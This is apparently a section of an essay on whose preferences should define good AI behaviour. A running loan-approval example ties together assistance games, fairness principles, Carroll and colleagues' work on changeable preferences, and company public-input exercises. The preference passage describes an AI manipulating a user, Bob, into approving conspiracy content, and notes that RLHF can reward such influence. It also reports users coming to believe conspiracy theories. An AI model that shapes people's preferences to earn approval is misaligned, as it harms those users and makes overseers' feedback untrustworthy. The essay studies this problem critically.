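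A public process could go further, and slow review leaves time even for Christiano's "democracy-in-the-loop". If 12 citizens each read the lender's monthly sample of 100 files, the reading would take 300 hours in total and cost $18,000 at the lender's wages. Having them choose the measure once a year and leaving the files to the analyst would be cheaper and probably better. Someone would still have to choose the citizens and write the questions.

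### Learning the objective from people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues have proposed that designers shouldn't give an AI a fixed goal. In their model, called an assistance game, a person and an AI share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with several possible goals and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it watches what the person does. A later review would then be evidence about the person's goal rather than the definition of it.

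Suppose the lender's AI assigns a 60% probability to the lender wanting profit and a 40% probability to the lender wanting the borrower's welfare. The applicant with a 20% risk needs a car.

1. Approving the loan is worth 0.6 × −$108 + 0.4 × $600, or about $175, on average. Refusing is worth nothing.
2. If the AI asks the analyst first, it can refuse if the goal is profit and approve if it is welfare, which is worth 0.4 × $600, or $240.
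3. Asking therefore gains about $65 and costs $15 of the analyst's time, so the AI should ask.

The AI can also learn what the analyst cares about by watching her decisions. Under the RLHF formula, an analyst who cares about profit would approve such a loan 25% of the time, and one who cares about welfare would almost always approve it. If the AI sees her approve one, its probability that she cares about welfare rises from 40% to 72%. A second approval raises it to 91%. Asking her is then worth less than $10, so the AI stops.

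This method is attractive because the AI defers to people for as long as it is unsure what they want. But the AI in the example considers only two goals, so if the analyst approved both loans for another reason, such as liking the applicants, it would draw the wrong conclusion and stop asking. The method also leaves open whose behaviour the AI should watch. If it watches the analyst, it will learn what she wants, or what her employer tells her to want, and the borrower will still have no say in what counts as a good outcome.

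### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that they don't need to discover which moral theory is true to find them. He discussed three approaches: find values that most moral traditions already share, ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society, or combine people's actual views through voting or a similar method.

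Human rights are the most common proposal for shared values. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to base the meaning of the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the lender, this would rule out a model that discriminates by race, but it wouldn't settle whether profit or the borrower's welfare should decide an ordinary application.

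Imagining that one doesn't know one's own position is more informative about ordinary applications. Someone with an equal chance of being the lender or the applicant would add the two amounts in the table. She would approve the holiday loan (+$146) and the car loan at 20% risk (+$492), and refuse the car loan at 40% risk. None of the three measures produces this set of decisions. Her decisions depend on her attitude to risk, though. If she dreaded being the defaulter and counted the defaulter's $3,000 loss double, the total for the 20% applicant would fall to −$108 and she would refuse the loan.

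Voting can fail to produce a clear winner, which is a well-known difficulty. Suppose the lender's staff rank repayment first, profit second and welfare third. Its owners rank profit first, welfare second and repayment third, and its borrowers rank welfare first, repayment second and profit third. If each group has one vote, repayment beats profit, profit beats welfare and welfare beats repayment, all by two to one. If the options are voted on in pairs, whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result.

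Even so, an objection from someone who would lose under a rule is easier to answer if people accepted the rule beforehand than if the lender wrote it alone. Gabriel's approach at least gives a refused applicant a reason other than the lender's profit.

### When advice changes the preferences that judge it

All these answers assume that the preferences of the people who choose or apply the standard don't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change at each step, partly because of what the AI does, and the person can score the same event differently before and after a change.

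In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would score this −100 each time, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one +100. If the AI shows him five, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- Bob as he was at the start gives −500.
- Bob as he is at each moment gives −100 and then four scores of +100, for a total of +300.
- Bob as he is at the end gives +500, because he now approves even of the first one.

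After-the-fact review resembles judging an AI by people's final preferences. It is sensible to trust later judgements because people often know more and have thought longer by then. But if the AI has shaped a person's later preferences, their approval is weak evidence that the outcome was good. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people, and that standard RLHF can be seen as doing something similar, because raters compare answers after reading them.

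Most of the Claude users who came to believe conspiracy theories expressed no regret. Suppose a lender's AI writes to an applicant who dislikes debt and persuades her that everyone borrows for holidays. If the lender asks a year later whether she is glad she took the loan, she may sincerely say yes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
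|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI forbidden to alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
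| The person's now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |

Using people's original preferences can also go wrong, even though it seems the safest choice. The researchers imagine Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

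The paper's examples are small and hypothetical, so they show that these incentives can exist but not how strong they are in real products. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

Requiring that every version of a person benefit is too strict for general use, but the lender could adopt a weaker form of the rule. It could ask each applicant what she wants before she sees any advice, ask her again after 12 months, and count a loan as good for her only if it satisfies both answers. If the answers conflict, a reviewer should read what the AI wrote to her.

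The analyst's preferences can change as well. After a year of reading the AI's recommendations, she may see a 12% risk as normal when she once thought it reckless. The lender could keep some files that she rated before the AI was introduced and have her rate them again each year. If her ratings change, she might have learned something, but she should be able to explain what.

### Who had a say in 2025 and 2026

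The companies that build the most widely used AI systems publish the standards they train those systems to meet, and have asked outsiders for their views. In every case the company kept the final decision.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the largest recent exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

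The participants influenced the standard, but OpenAI decided what went into it. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also chose the prompts, required participants to read English and didn't check the final proposals with them. The 80% figure depends on how OpenAI's own model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges most of this, and adds that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy.

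Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. In it, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which is the same kind of choice as the lender's between welfare and profit.

Claude's constitution is, by its own description, the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for the model. Its credited authors are Anthropic staff and, unusually, several Claude models. The acknowledgements also include 15 outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses, so it serves the same purpose as a reviewer's instructions. Under the constitution, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests,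 but rankings made in training can only be based on an estimate of how someone's life will go.

Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic says it hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and the choice of behaviours to test, but it makes no commitment that they will.

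In an older experiment that gave the public more power, Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the company condensed the results into 75 principles for training a model. Participants agreed on most statements, although the software identified two distinct groups of opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method. The public's principles replace the developer's, but the developer still runs the process and decides whether to release the result.

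Participants in these exercises said which rules they liked or which answers they preferred. None of the exercises involved going back to people months after they had followed an AI's advice and asking them what should count as a good outcome. The lender could ask this in a letter to everyone whose application it decided a year ago, including those it refused.
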